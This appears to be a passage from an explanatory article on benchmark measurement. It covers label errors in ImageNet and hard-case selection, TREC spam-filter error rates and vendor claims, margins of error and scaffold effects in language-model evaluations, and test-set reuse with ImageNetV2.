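ImageNet is close to this point. Guo examined the mistakes of 66 supervised classifiers and found that wrong labels account for 18% of the mistakes made by AlexNet, the 2012 winner, and 42% of those made by the most accurate model. Images with several valid labels also cause correct answers to be counted as mistakes. Anzaku and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vasudevan and colleagues as finding that nearly half of the best classifiers' answers counted as errors were valid.

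Of the 48,114 images that show some ImageNet class, 4,150 have wrong original labels, so a system that always named an object in the picture would score at most 91.4% with the original labels. EVA-02 scored 91.3%. Its accuracy with the new labels is also about 91%, so it is far from perfect, but a better system could score only slightly higher with the original labels.

MNIST reached this stage earlier. The best systems make about 13 mistakes on its test digits, and Northcutt and colleagues found 15 doubtful labels among them. Mathematics and programming benchmarks also contain errors. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The programming benchmark SWE-bench contains faulty tests.

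### Why a collection of hard cases fills up with errors

Benchmark makers often respond to saturation by keeping only the cases that current systems get wrong, in order to make the test harder. This selects mislabeled images along with hard ones, because a system that gives the right answer to a mislabeled image is marked wrong.

Guo found that all 66 supervised classifiers got the same 1,892 of the 50,000 validation images wrong. Excluding images on which ReImageNet's annotators were unsure, 61% of these had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set. (The 11.1% is slightly lower than Volkov and colleagues' 12% because Guo left out the unsure cases.) A further 26% had a correct label but showed several labeled objects. Only 11% were correctly labeled pictures of one object, which are the images the maker of a hard benchmark is looking for.

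The arithmetic behind this is short. Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong labels in the whole collection, $f$ the share of all images that survive the selection, and $c$ the share of mislabeled images that survive it. Out of $N$ images, $\pi c N$ are mislabeled survivors and $fN$ are survivors, so the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

Guo's strictest selection kept about 21% of the mislabeled images but fewer than 2% of the correctly labeled ones. It kept 3.7% of all images. Since 11.1% of all images were mislabeled, the mislabeled share of those kept should be 11.1% × 21% / 3.7%, which is roughly the 61% that Guo observed. Stricter selection removes correctly labeled images faster than mislabeled ones because some classifier will eventually recognise a difficult dog, but few will call a sidewinder a horned viper. Each time the number of remaining images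 halves, the share of wrong labels rises about 1.4-fold.

The published benchmark ImageNet-Hard shows this effect. It consists of images that one image–text model misclassified in all 324 crops, and about half of them come from ImageNet. For 32% of that half, none of the answers the benchmark accepts is correct, according to ReImageNet's labels.

ImageNet-A, a robustness test covered in the section on other kinds of images, is an exception. It also contains pictures selected because a ResNet-50 got them wrong, but the network could choose among only 200 classes. When Guo applied a similar rule to ImageNet's validation images, 2.3% remained. Of these, 24% were mislabeled, compared with the 60% expected from the usual pattern. With all 1,000 classes allowed, 6.9% remained, and 28% of those were mislabeled. Removing 800 possible answers prevents many confusions, at about the same rate for correctly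 labeled and mislabeled images. In the formula, $c$ and $f$ fall together, so fewer images remain without a much higher share of label errors.

People also picked out clear pictures of single objects for ImageNet-A. Guo had one annotator check 200 of the published images. The annotator could decide on 140 and found 10% of those mislabeled, about the same as in ImageNet. Depending on the 60 undecided images, the share mislabeled among all 200 could be from 7% to 37%.

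Guo is the study's only author, and AI coding agents designed and ran the experiments under Guo's direction. The code is not yet public, so others can't easily check the work. But using the ReaL labels gives 69% instead of 61%, so the result doesn't depend on one set of labels. The pattern also held in ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs whose labels other people had checked. There, 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers missed were mislabeled.

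Benchmark makers can still select hard cases if they check the labels afterwards. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 for which both ReaL and ReImageNet confirmed that the picture shows only its labeled class. On average, 36 other models were right on 22% of the unchecked images and 44% of the checked ones. The checked images are still hard, since the same models were right on 79% of the whole validation set, but a wrong answer on them is much more likely to be the model's mistake.

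## Choosing the error measure: spam filters

The spam filter's 1% error rate in the earlier example could mean 100 advertisements in the inbox or 100 customers' orders in the spam folder. Even with perfect labels, whoever scores the filter has to decide how much each kind of mistake counts, and different reasonable choices can rank different filters first.

### Two errors and a threshold

A filter can block good mail, which is a false positive, or deliver spam, which is a false negative. Each error has its own rate:

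$$h = \frac{\text{good messages blocked}}{\text{all good messages}}, \qquad s = \frac{\text{spam messages delivered}}{\text{all spam messages}}.$$

*TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack and Lynam, 2005) compares these rates to road deaths and fuel consumption. A car designer wants to reduce both, but adding them together would be meaningless.

Most filters give each message a score for how likely it is to be spam, and block it if the score is above a threshold. With a higher threshold, the filter blocks fewer good messages but delivers more spam. A single pair of rates therefore describes the filter at only one threshold, which its owner can change.

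An evaluator can see all the settings at once by moving the threshold from one end of the scale to the other and plotting both error rates at each point. The result is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If one filter's curve is better than another's at every point, that filter is the better choice no matter how serious each kind of mistake is. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much good mail the owner is willing to lose.

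The area above the curve summarizes it in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen spam message gets a lower score than a randomly chosen good message. A perfect filter has an area of 0%, and random scores give 50%. The best filter in the 2005 tests described below had an area of 0.019% on the public collection, so it put about one in 5,000 pairs of spam and good messages in the wrong order.

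### The TREC spam track

The tests were part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations run by NIST. Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, coordinated its spam track from 2005 to 2007. Cormack (2006) reports in *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* that the first round tested 53 filters on 318,482 messages from four collections.

The track's software gave a filter one message at a time, in order of arrival. The filter returned a verdict and a score. The software then revealed the correct label, which the filter could learn from, before sending the next message.

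With this procedure, a filter learns only from the past, as it would in use. Many other studies used tenfold cross-validation, in which researchers divide the messages into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth. With that method, the training messages can be newer than the test messages. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) points out that this assumes spam doesn't change over time. Replaying old mail in order avoids that assumption, but because the spam is already recorded, its senders can't react to the filter.

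The feedback was less realistic, because it simulated a user who notices every mistake and reports it immediately. Real users read their mail in batches. *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2006) describes a version in which the labels arrived late, by an average of 500 to 1,000 messages depending on the collection. With a few exceptions, the filters did worse. The following year's tests, summarised in *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2007), also simulated users who never report mistakes.

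The filters had no network access during the tests, which kept conditions the same for everyone and protected private mail. Filters in normal use can consult sender blacklists and other outside sources, so the results show how well the filters worked without that help.

Few people will publish their own mail, so the track used both private and public collections. The public collection for 2005 combined 39,399 good messages, mostly from the energy company Enron, with 52,790 spam messages. US regulators had released Enron's mail during an investigation. Most of the spam was from 2005, so the organisers altered it to look as if Enron employees had received it in 2001 and 2002, and removed giveaways such as incorrect daylight saving time. Anyone could rerun a test on this collection, but its good mail and spam came from different places and years.

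The three private collections were real people's mail. Participants sent in their programs, and the owners of the mail ran them. This made the tests more realistic, but outsiders could not inspect the messages or check the labels. The 2007 public collection contains all 75,419 messages delivered to one server over three months, so it did not need to mix sources (Cormack and Lynam, 2007, *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*).

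### Labeling the mail

The track defined spam as unwanted mail sent indiscriminately by someone with no current relationship to the recipient. This definition was hard to apply to strangers' mail. The people labeling Enron's messages first marked many betting-pool announcements and stock tips as spam, then decided these were legitimate.

The organisers looked for labelling mistakes by running several filters over each collection and having a person recheck every message where a filter and the label disagreed. They corrected the labels and repeated the process with other filters. The original labels for the mail of a user called Mr. X came from his reports to his spam filter. The checks found 421 spam messages that had been labelled as good. Without the corrections, a filter that blocked those messages would have appeared to be blocking good mail. Cormack and Lynam estimate that the uncorrected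 labels would have inflated the false positive rate of the best filters more than tenfold.

The method cannot find a labeling mistake that every filter also makes. People also label a small share of messages inconsistently. Cormack describes how William Yerazunis, who developed one of the filters, carefully labeled the same 1,900 messages twice and disagreed with himself on three. His disagreement rate of 0.16% is higher than the error rate at which the track compared filters, which was 0.1% of good mail blocked.

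### One set of results, several winners

The organisers refused to report accuracy. They argued that developers who optimise it choose thresholds at odds with what a filter is for. They still wanted one number based on the verdicts alone, so they used the logistic average of the two error rates:

$$\text{lam} = \operatorname{logit}^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(h)+\operatorname{logit}(s)}{2}\right), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(x)=\log\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

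The fraction $x/(1-x)$ is the odds of an error. The formula takes the logarithm of the odds for each kind of error, averages the two logarithms and converts the average back into a percentage. Halving the odds of blocking good mail therefore lowers the final percentage as much as halving the odds of delivering spam. For small error rates, the logistic average is almost the same as the square root of $h \times s$.

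Cormack lists results on the public collection for 17 filters, the best from each organisation or project. The table shows four of them. The accuracy figures and accuracy ranks are calculated from the published error rates and the numbers of good and spam messages.

| Filter | Good mail blocked | Spam delivered | Accuracy (rank) | Logistic average (rank) | Spam delivered when 0.1% of good mail is blocked (rank) | Rank by area above the ROC curve |
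|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogofilter | 0.01% | 10.47% | 94.0% (15) | 0.30% (1) | 3.4% (5) | 5 |
| ijsSPAM2 | 0.23% | 0.95% | 99.4% (1) | 0.47% (2) | 1.8% (1) | 1 |
| CRM114 | 2.56% | 0.15% | 98.8% (7) | 0.63% (5) | 2.6% (3) | 3 |
| DSPAM | 1.04% | 0.99% | 99.0% (4) | 1.01% (9) | 88.8% (15) | 11 |

Bogofilter, an open-source program, ranks first by logistic average and 15th by accuracy. It blocked about four of the 39,399 good messages but delivered more than 5,500 spam messages. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so the delivered spam almost entirely determines Bogofilter's accuracy score.

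DSPAM has the opposite problem. It ranks fourth by accuracy, with both error rates at about 1%. But to lose only one good message in a thousand, an owner would have to raise the threshold so far that DSPAM let through 88.8% of the spam.

The best filter overall was ijsSPAM2, from Andrej Bratko and a colleague at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia. It uses data compression, which stores a text in less space if it resembles text already processed. The filter scores a new message by the difference between how compactly it could encode the message after earlier spam and after earlier good mail. Its success surprised Cormack, who also found that popular open-source filters were neither as good nor as bad as earlier reports had claimed. These results are two decades old, so they are no guide to which filter to install now.

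The summary measures can mislead too. The area above the ROC curve covers every threshold, including those nobody would use. A bug made one of IBM's filters fail on every message larger than 100 kilobytes. With the four collections combined, that filter ranked 22nd of 46 by area, but fourth by the amount of spam it delivered when it blocked 0.1% of good mail. A user who never receives large attachments might reasonably go by the fourth-place rank.

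The logistic average can rank a filter highly even when it lets most spam through. On the smallest private collection, Bogofilter blocked none of the good mail but delivered 73% of the spam, yet it ranked third of 53. The formula is undefined when an error rate is exactly zero, so the result also depends on what number the evaluation software substitutes for the zero. Bogofilter's published average of 1.15% implies that the software used about 0.005%.

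### What a lost message costs

A user who knows roughly how bad each kind of mistake is can compare thresholds directly. On the public collection, ijsSPAM2 lets through 1.78% of spam when its threshold blocks 0.1% of good mail, and 9.89% when its threshold blocks 0.01%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 messages, first with equal numbers of good and spam messages and then with mostly good mail.

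| | Looser setting (blocks 0.1% of good mail) | Stricter setting (blocks 0.01%) |
|---|---|---|
| **5,000 good, 5,000 spam** | | |
| Good messages blocked | 5 | 0.5 |
| Spam messages delivered | 89 | 494.5 |
| Accuracy | 99.06% | 95.05% |
| **9,000 good, 1,000 spam** | | |
| Good messages blocked | 9 | 0.9 |
| Spam messages delivered | 17.8 | 98.9 |
| Accuracy | 99.73% | 99.00% |
| **Logistic average, either mix** | 0.42% | 0.33% |

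With equal numbers of good and spam messages, the looser setting is four percentage points more accurate. The stricter setting saves 4.5 more good messages but delivers 405.5 more spam messages, or about 90 for each good message saved. If losing a good message is worse than receiving 90 spam messages, the stricter setting is better despite its lower accuracy.

In general, let $G$ and $S$ be the numbers of good and spam messages. The break-even cost of a lost good message, measured in delivered spam messages, is

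$$c^* = \frac{(s_{\text{strict}} - s_{\text{loose}})\,S}{(h_{\text{loose}} - h_{\text{strict}})\,G}.$$

For these two settings, $c^*$ is about 90 times the ratio of spam to good mail. With 9,000 good and 1,000 spam messages, $c^*$ falls to about 10, because a strict threshold lets through little extra spam when little spam arrives.

The base rate, meaning how common a class is among the cases a system handles, therefore affects which setting is better. For spam, it varies a lot from person to person, from 82% of Mr. X's mail to about 11% of each of the other two private collections. If the error rates were the same for everyone, the break-even cost would be about 400 for Mr. X and 11 or 12 for the other two.

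The logistic average is better at the stricter setting in every mailbox because its formula doesn't include the base rate. Moving to that setting cuts the odds of blocking a good message tenfold and raises the odds of delivering spam about sixfold, so the average improves no matter how much a lost message harms the user.

Some researchers have adjusted accuracy for the harm of losing good mail by counting each blocked good message as several mistakes, typically 9, 99 or 999. With equal numbers of good and spam messages, a weight of 9 favours the looser setting here and a weight of 99 the stricter one. Cormack notes that the choice of weight isn't obvious. Even two good messages from the same mailbox can differ greatly in importance. Few people would miss an airline's advertisement. A traveller who doesn't receive an electronic ticket will notice and go looking for it, but a message from a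 spouse saying to come home right away may be useless an hour later.

The 9.89% figure is also less certain than it looks, because 0.01% of the good mail in the public collection is only about four messages.

### Accuracy, precision and recall when a class is rare

If 95% of incoming mail is spam, a filter that blocks everything is 95% accurate. A filter that delivers everything can also be highly accurate when the messages it should catch are rare. If one message in 1,000 is phishing (an attempt to trick the recipient into revealing passwords or sending money), such a filter is 99.9% accurate but catches no phishing.

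Suppose a phishing filter has the error rates of the looser setting above, and 1,000 out of a million messages are phishing. The filter catches about 982 of them, misses 18 and blocks 999 good messages. Its accuracy is 99.898%, slightly lower than that of the filter that does nothing.

Precision and recall make the difference visible. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class that the filter flags:

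$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{phishing flagged}}{\text{everything flagged}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{phishing flagged}}{\text{all phishing}}.$$

This filter has a recall of 98.2%, but its precision is only 49.6%, so about half of its alarms are false. The filter that does nothing has a recall of zero. (It has no precision, because it flags nothing.)

Recall is simply $1-s$ and doesn't depend on the base rate if the error rates stay fixed. Precision does. Its dependence is easiest to see in odds:

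$$\text{odds that a flagged message is phishing} = \text{odds before filtering} \times \frac{1-s}{h}.$$

The last fraction is about 982 for this filter. Before filtering, the odds of phishing are 1 to 999, so a flag raises them to about even. If half the messages were phishing, the same filter would have a precision of 99.9%. A developer who tests on equal numbers of phishing and good messages will therefore greatly overestimate the precision customers see.

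Cormack argues against using precision to evaluate spam filters, because it varies with the amount of spam and doesn't measure what share of good mail the filter blocks. This is a good reason not to compare precision across collections with different base rates. But precision is useful when somebody has to act on every alarm. A security team that investigates each flagged message can use precision to estimate what share of its investigations will be wasted, and recall to estimate what share of attacks it will miss.

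Precision and recall suit searches for rare things, provided the test data has the same base rate as the setting where the system will be used. For an ordinary mailbox, the share of good mail blocked and the share of spam delivered are more useful. Anyone who knows these two rates and what share of their own mail is spam can calculate the filter's precision for that mail.

### From test collections to live mail

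A filter's error rates can differ between a test collection and a real mailbox. Cormack reviews an early study by Sahami and colleagues, who first tested a filter on messages selected from a user's inbox. It blocked no good mail and delivered 1.7% of the spam. They then trained the same kind of filter on all the mail one person received over a period and tested it on the following week's mail. It blocked 1.7% of the good mail and delivered 20% of the spam. The absence of blocked good mail in the first test was weak evidence, because the collection had only 211 good messages for training and testing together. But Cormack concludes that the error rate on the more realistic sample was too high for the filter to be useful.

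The TREC results also varied between collections. At the setting that blocked 0.1% of good mail, ijsSPAM2 delivered 1.78% of the spam in the public collection, but 9.72%, 12.13% and 10.31% in the three private ones. Using the public figure to predict the private ones would have underestimated the share of spam delivered by a factor of five to seven.

Cormack and Lynam had expected the public collection's results to be anomalous, but their preliminary analysis found that public and private results differed no more than the private results differed from each other. This may be fair for the filters as a group, but for ijsSPAM2 the public collection was the easiest of the four by every summary measure, perhaps because it mixed old company mail with newer spam. Small numbers also contribute to the difference, since the smallest private collection had only 775 spam messages to learn from, and 0.1%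 of its good mail is about six messages.

Errors on live mail are difficult to measure directly because blocked good mail is much harder to count than delivered spam. Users see delivered spam in their inboxes and can report it, but they seldom search the spam folder, and some filters reject messages without keeping a copy. A sender whose message bounces may also give up writing, and no count of blocked messages will include the ones they would have sent.

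### What mail providers report

According to Google's product page *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing attempts and malware. This figure is for recall. A filter that blocked every message would score 100%, so the figure doesn't show how much good mail Gmail blocks. Gmail also blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, according to the page. At a recall of just over 99.9%, almost 10,000 a minute could still get through.

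The same percentage has appeared with other meanings. Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) uses it only for phishing and malware. An older ITPro article, *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*, quotes the company as claiming "over 99.9% accuracy" at keeping unwanted messages out of the inbox, and says that Google put spam at 50–70% of the mail Gmail receives. If "accuracy" meant the share of all mail classified correctly, and half the mail were spam, Gmail could deliver no spam and still block up to 0.2% of good mail.

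Google also publishes relative figures. According to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes in the first month of one holiday season than a year earlier. Better filtering could explain the drop, but so could fewer attacks or fewer users reporting the scams they received.

Microsoft (2026) reports that from February to April 2026, its email filter, Defender, missed 59% fewer serious threats per 1,000 users than the next-best rival among email gateways, which check mail before it reaches the inbox. This measure depends on how many attacks each product's users receive as well as how many the product stops. If one product's users received twice as many attacks as another's, it would miss twice as many per user even if both filters were equally good.

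Microsoft has also changed its definition of "missed". In March 2026, it counted a threat as missed if a product didn't detect it before delivery. An earlier definition also considered whether the product removed the threat shortly after delivery. This change makes it hard to interpret the company's statement that the gap has stayed consistent over four reporting periods.

Another problem is that a comparison can count a missed attack only if the attack appears in its data. For its first comparison, Microsoft used threat data from organisations that ran one of seven other gateways together with Defender. *Seeing the Full Picture*, by its competitor Proofpoint, has a similar weakness. It counts the advanced threats that Proofpoint's product detected behind other companies' filters over a year. There were 505 per 1,000 users behind Google's, 408 behind Microsoft's and 238 behind Cisco's, but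 these figures leave out attacks that Proofpoint's product also missed. Both companies have an interest in the result, and each uses its own detections to judge its rivals.

The companies in these comparisons disagree about how to read them. Microsoft's charts also cover add-on products that work alongside Defender, and one chart shows little activity by Check Point's product. Check Point's *Prevention Before the Inbox* attributes this to a design that stops threats before delivery, leaving little to remove afterwards.

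Outsiders cannot recalculate these figures without the customers' mail and the labels. Redmondmag's *New Email Security Transparency Dashboard for Office 365 Defender* (2025) describes a tool that lets Microsoft's business customers see the two error rates for their own messages and compare their detection rates with Microsoft's averages. These local rates are more useful to a buyer than a worldwide percentage. But the tool relies partly on users' reports, and Mr. X's reports left 421 spam messages labeled as good mail.

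In an independent test from May 2026, Virus Bulletin (2026) found that Microsoft 365's built-in filter let through 108 of 25,610 spam messages (0.4%), none of 3,704 phishing messages and 6 of 234 malware samples (2.6%). The test was meant to certify two add-on products, and its report includes a note limiting what it evaluates about Microsoft 365. Because there were so few malware samples, a single miss rate for all the unwanted mail would be close to the 0.4% for spam and would hide a malware rate six times as high.

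## Ruling out chance, test-set reuse and prior exposure

If Virus Bulletin had tested Microsoft's filter on another 234 malware samples from the same source, the miss rate might by chance have been 1% or 5% instead of 2.6%. Chance is one of three reasons why a correctly calculated score can be a poor estimate of expected error. Developers may also have scored many versions of a system on the same test set and kept the best, or the training data may have included the test cases or their answers.

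### The margin of error

The standard error measures how far a score typically lies from the value it estimates. If a system is right on a share $p$ of $n$ independent cases, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

In about 95% of tests, the measured accuracy falls within 1.96 standard errors of the expected accuracy, and researchers usually report that distance as the margin of error. A classifier with 90% accuracy on 50,000 images has a standard error of 0.13 percentage points and a margin of 0.26 points either way. A system that solves 80% of 500 programming tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points and a margin of 3.5, so its expected accuracy could easily be 77% or 83%. (The formula is unreliable when there are only a few mistakes. For the six missed malware samples, an exact method gives a range of about 1% to 5.5%.)

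The formula assumes that every case is independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much this assumption matters for language models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong. Miller corrects for this by comparing every pair of questions about the same passage and raising the standard error if the model tends to get both right or both wrong. For one model's DROP score, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the score was about as precise as one from 1,000 independent questions.

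### Comparing two systems case by case

Suppose system A solves 400 of 500 tasks and system B solves 385, so A leads by three percentage points. If each had been tested on a different set of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}$, or 2.6 points. The 95% margin of error would be 5.1 points, so A's lead could easily be luck.

But A and B took the same test, and many of its tasks are easy for both or hard for both. Those tasks say nothing about which system is better, so an evaluator can concentrate on the tasks that only one of them solved. Let $d$ be the share of such tasks and $\Delta$ the difference in accuracy. The standard error of the difference is then

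$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}.$$

If A alone solved 25 tasks and B alone solved 10, A leads by three points with a margin of error of 2.3, so A is probably better. If A alone solved 70 and B alone solved 55, the lead is still three points, but the margin of error is 4.4, so the lead could be due to chance. The totals are the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only the totals can't tell which case applies. Miller therefore recommends that developers publish the paired difference and its standard error whenever they compare models.

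### What repeated runs can and cannot show

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. An evaluator can reduce this variation by asking each question several times and averaging. If $x$ is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single answer and $K$ the number of runs, the variance of the average score is

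$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right).$$

The term $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ comes from the choice of questions, so more runs do not reduce it. In an example from Miller, the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice then cuts the total variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

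Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applied this to HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models with scores near 50% must differ by 11 points before the usual comparison of totals can rule out chance. Either pairing or averaging over repeated runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that variation between a model's own answers to the same question usually matters more in paired comparisons than the choice of questions, so averaging is often worth the extra runs.

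If a model gets nearly the same score ten times on the same 100 questions, we know how well it does on those questions but not on 100 others. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 computer tasks, for basing its margins of error only on the differences between runs.

Lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its words are, is another shortcut that can fail to reduce the variance of a score. In Miller's example, a model at temperature zero always correctly answers the questions it used to get right more than half the time and always fails the others. The variance is the same as for a single run at the normal setting, but it now comes entirely from the choice of questions, so averaging repeated runs cannot reduce it. The model has also been tested at a setting that its users may not choose.

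### Test settings and agent software

Standard errors leave out the uncertainty that comes from the evaluator's own choices. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, who found that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40–60% too small. On that estimate, the real uncertainty is about 1.7 to 2.5 times what evaluators report.

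Even a multiple-choice test can be run in different ways. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. Epoch AI found that four popular programs for running it give the model different instructions and use temperatures from 0 to 1. With different prompts and temperatures, one model, gpt-oss, scored between 74% and 80%. Chance could explain this range, since the margin of error on 198 questions is almost six points, and Epoch AI saw similar variation when it repeated the test with the same settings. A news report, The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, attributes the range to the settings and doesn't mention chance.

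Epoch AI also checked whether developers report inflated scores on GPQA Diamond. It compared the published scores of eight models with its own results and found no significant difference for any of them. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but the average gap was only 0.7 points. The check could detect only large exaggerations, because any individual score had to be off by about four to six points for the difference to be significant.

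The effects are much larger when a model acts as an agent, meaning that it works through a task in many steps with tools for reading files and running programs. The software that gives the model its instructions and tools is called a scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs to real Python programs, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, give a more extreme case. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model with one scaffold, but the same model got 33% with Epoch AI's. Some models often failed to call the tools in Epoch AI's scaffold correctly, and each such failure could cost them a task they might otherwise have solved. (ARC-AGI-3, covered in the section on game scores, also has two test setups with very different results.)

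A model's score also depends on which company runs it. Epoch AI sent the GPQA questions to several open models through different online services and counted technical failures as wrong answers. According to The Decoder, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through two of the services and below 40% through two others. Some services cut answers short or returned nothing, so the low scores reflect faulty delivery more than the model's knowledge of science. Epoch AI does not count such failures in the scores it normally publishes.

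A larger test set does not reduce any of these differences. To find out which model is better, evaluators should run every model with the same scaffold. If they want to know how much a model can do, they need the scaffold that suits it best, and the score then applies to the model and scaffold together.

### Picking the best of many attempts

Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a system on the same 500 tasks, and each version has an expected accuracy of 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 82.8% on average. The developer's only mistake is publishing that score as an estimate of the version's expected accuracy, which is still 80%. In practice, versions of the same system make many of the same mistakes, so the overestimate is smaller.

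Singh and colleagues found a similar problem on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Some companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) cite this study in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that machines can never have general human intelligence, and they use such findings against benchmarks as a whole. The finding supports only the narrower conclusion that scores from companies with more private attempts are likely to be more inflated.

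If developers choose all their systems before seeing any test results, even a huge number of them does little harm. For $k$ such systems and $n$ test cases, all the measured errors lie close to the expected errors at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\max_{i \le k}\left|\hat{R}(f_i)-R(f_i)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 10,000 systems and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the right-hand side is 1.1 percentage points with 95% probability. The number of systems has little effect because it appears only inside a logarithm.

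The guarantee fails when developers use earlier scores to design the next system. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt describe an extreme example in *The Ladder* (2015). Take a test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 lists of random answers, keeps the roughly 500 lists that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each of these lists agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined list scores about 57% on the test but would score 50% on new questions. In this kind of attack the gap between measured and expected accuracy grows roughly in proportion to

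$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}},$$

so once the number of submissions approaches the number of test cases, the score can be worthless.

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, is a rule for running a public ranking. It announces a new best score only if a submission beats the old one by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Random submissions almost never clear the margin, so the attacker learns nothing from them. Blum and Hardt proved that the announced best error then stays within a distance of order

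$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

of the lowest expected error among the submissions, however their developers chose them. The number of submissions is back inside a logarithm. As a numerical guarantee this is loose (for ImageNet it comes to several percentage points), but it explains how a test set can survive a lot of use.

Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues proposed a related method in *The reusable holdout* (2015). Their program compares a system's results on the training set and the test set. If the two are close, it returns only the training result. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test result with a little random noise added. Developers therefore get information about the test set only when they have started to fit the training data too closely.

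### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

Hardly anyone used such protections on ImageNet. By 2019, researchers had been tuning systems on the same validation images for almost ten years. To find out how much this had inflated the scores, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

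The researchers searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from about the same period as ImageNet's. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw 48 candidates for a class at a time and marked the ones that belonged to it, following instructions based on those used for ImageNet. At least ten workers judged each image. The researchers mixed in images from the original validation set to compare how often workers selected old and new pictures. They then chose ten new images per class so that the selection rates matched those of the old images, and removed incorrect labels by hand. The resulting set of 10,000 photographs is known as ImageNetV2. They also built a new test set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10.

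Every classifier did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The classifier with the best score on the original ImageNet images dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The best top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss that Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress.

The researchers divide the drop into three parts. In the notation of the first section, $\hat{R}$ and $R$ are the measured and expected error on the old kind of image, and $\hat{R}'$ and $R'$ are the same on the new kind:

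$$\hat{R}'-\hat{R} = \underbrace{(R-\hat{R})}_{\text{reuse}} + \underbrace{(R'-R)}_{\text{different images}} + \underbrace{(\hat{R}'-R')}_{\text{chance}}.$$

Chance can't explain a drop of this size, since the margin of error on 10,000 images is at most one point.

If reuse were to blame, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. They lost slightly less. On ImageNet, the accuracies lie close to the line

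$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%,$$

so each point gained on the old images was worth 1.1 points on the new ones. For CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.7. The ranking also hardly changed. AlexNet stayed in 64th place, and the classifier that had been fourth moved up to first.

Recht and colleagues therefore blame the images. They tested this by choosing two more sets from the same collection of Flickr pictures, with higher selection rates:

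| New test set | Average share of workers who selected each image | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% for every image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest available | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labeled photographs from the same source, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between them. Classifiers do worse on pictures that fewer workers selected, so a small change in how people choose the images can affect accuracy more than years of research. In a small test on CIFAR-10, human labelers showed no significant drop in accuracy on the new images.

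Workers selected 71% of the old images on average and 73% of the matched new ones, so the matched set should have been about equally hard. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues offered an explanation for why it was harder. With only about ten judgments per image, some poor images got a high selection rate by luck and entered the new set. After remeasuring the rates and correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

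Recht and colleagues could not rule out every effect of test-set reuse. If tuning had inflated all the scores by the same amount, the ranking and the slope would look the same as they do now. To test for that, researchers need a second test set drawn at random from the same collection as the first.

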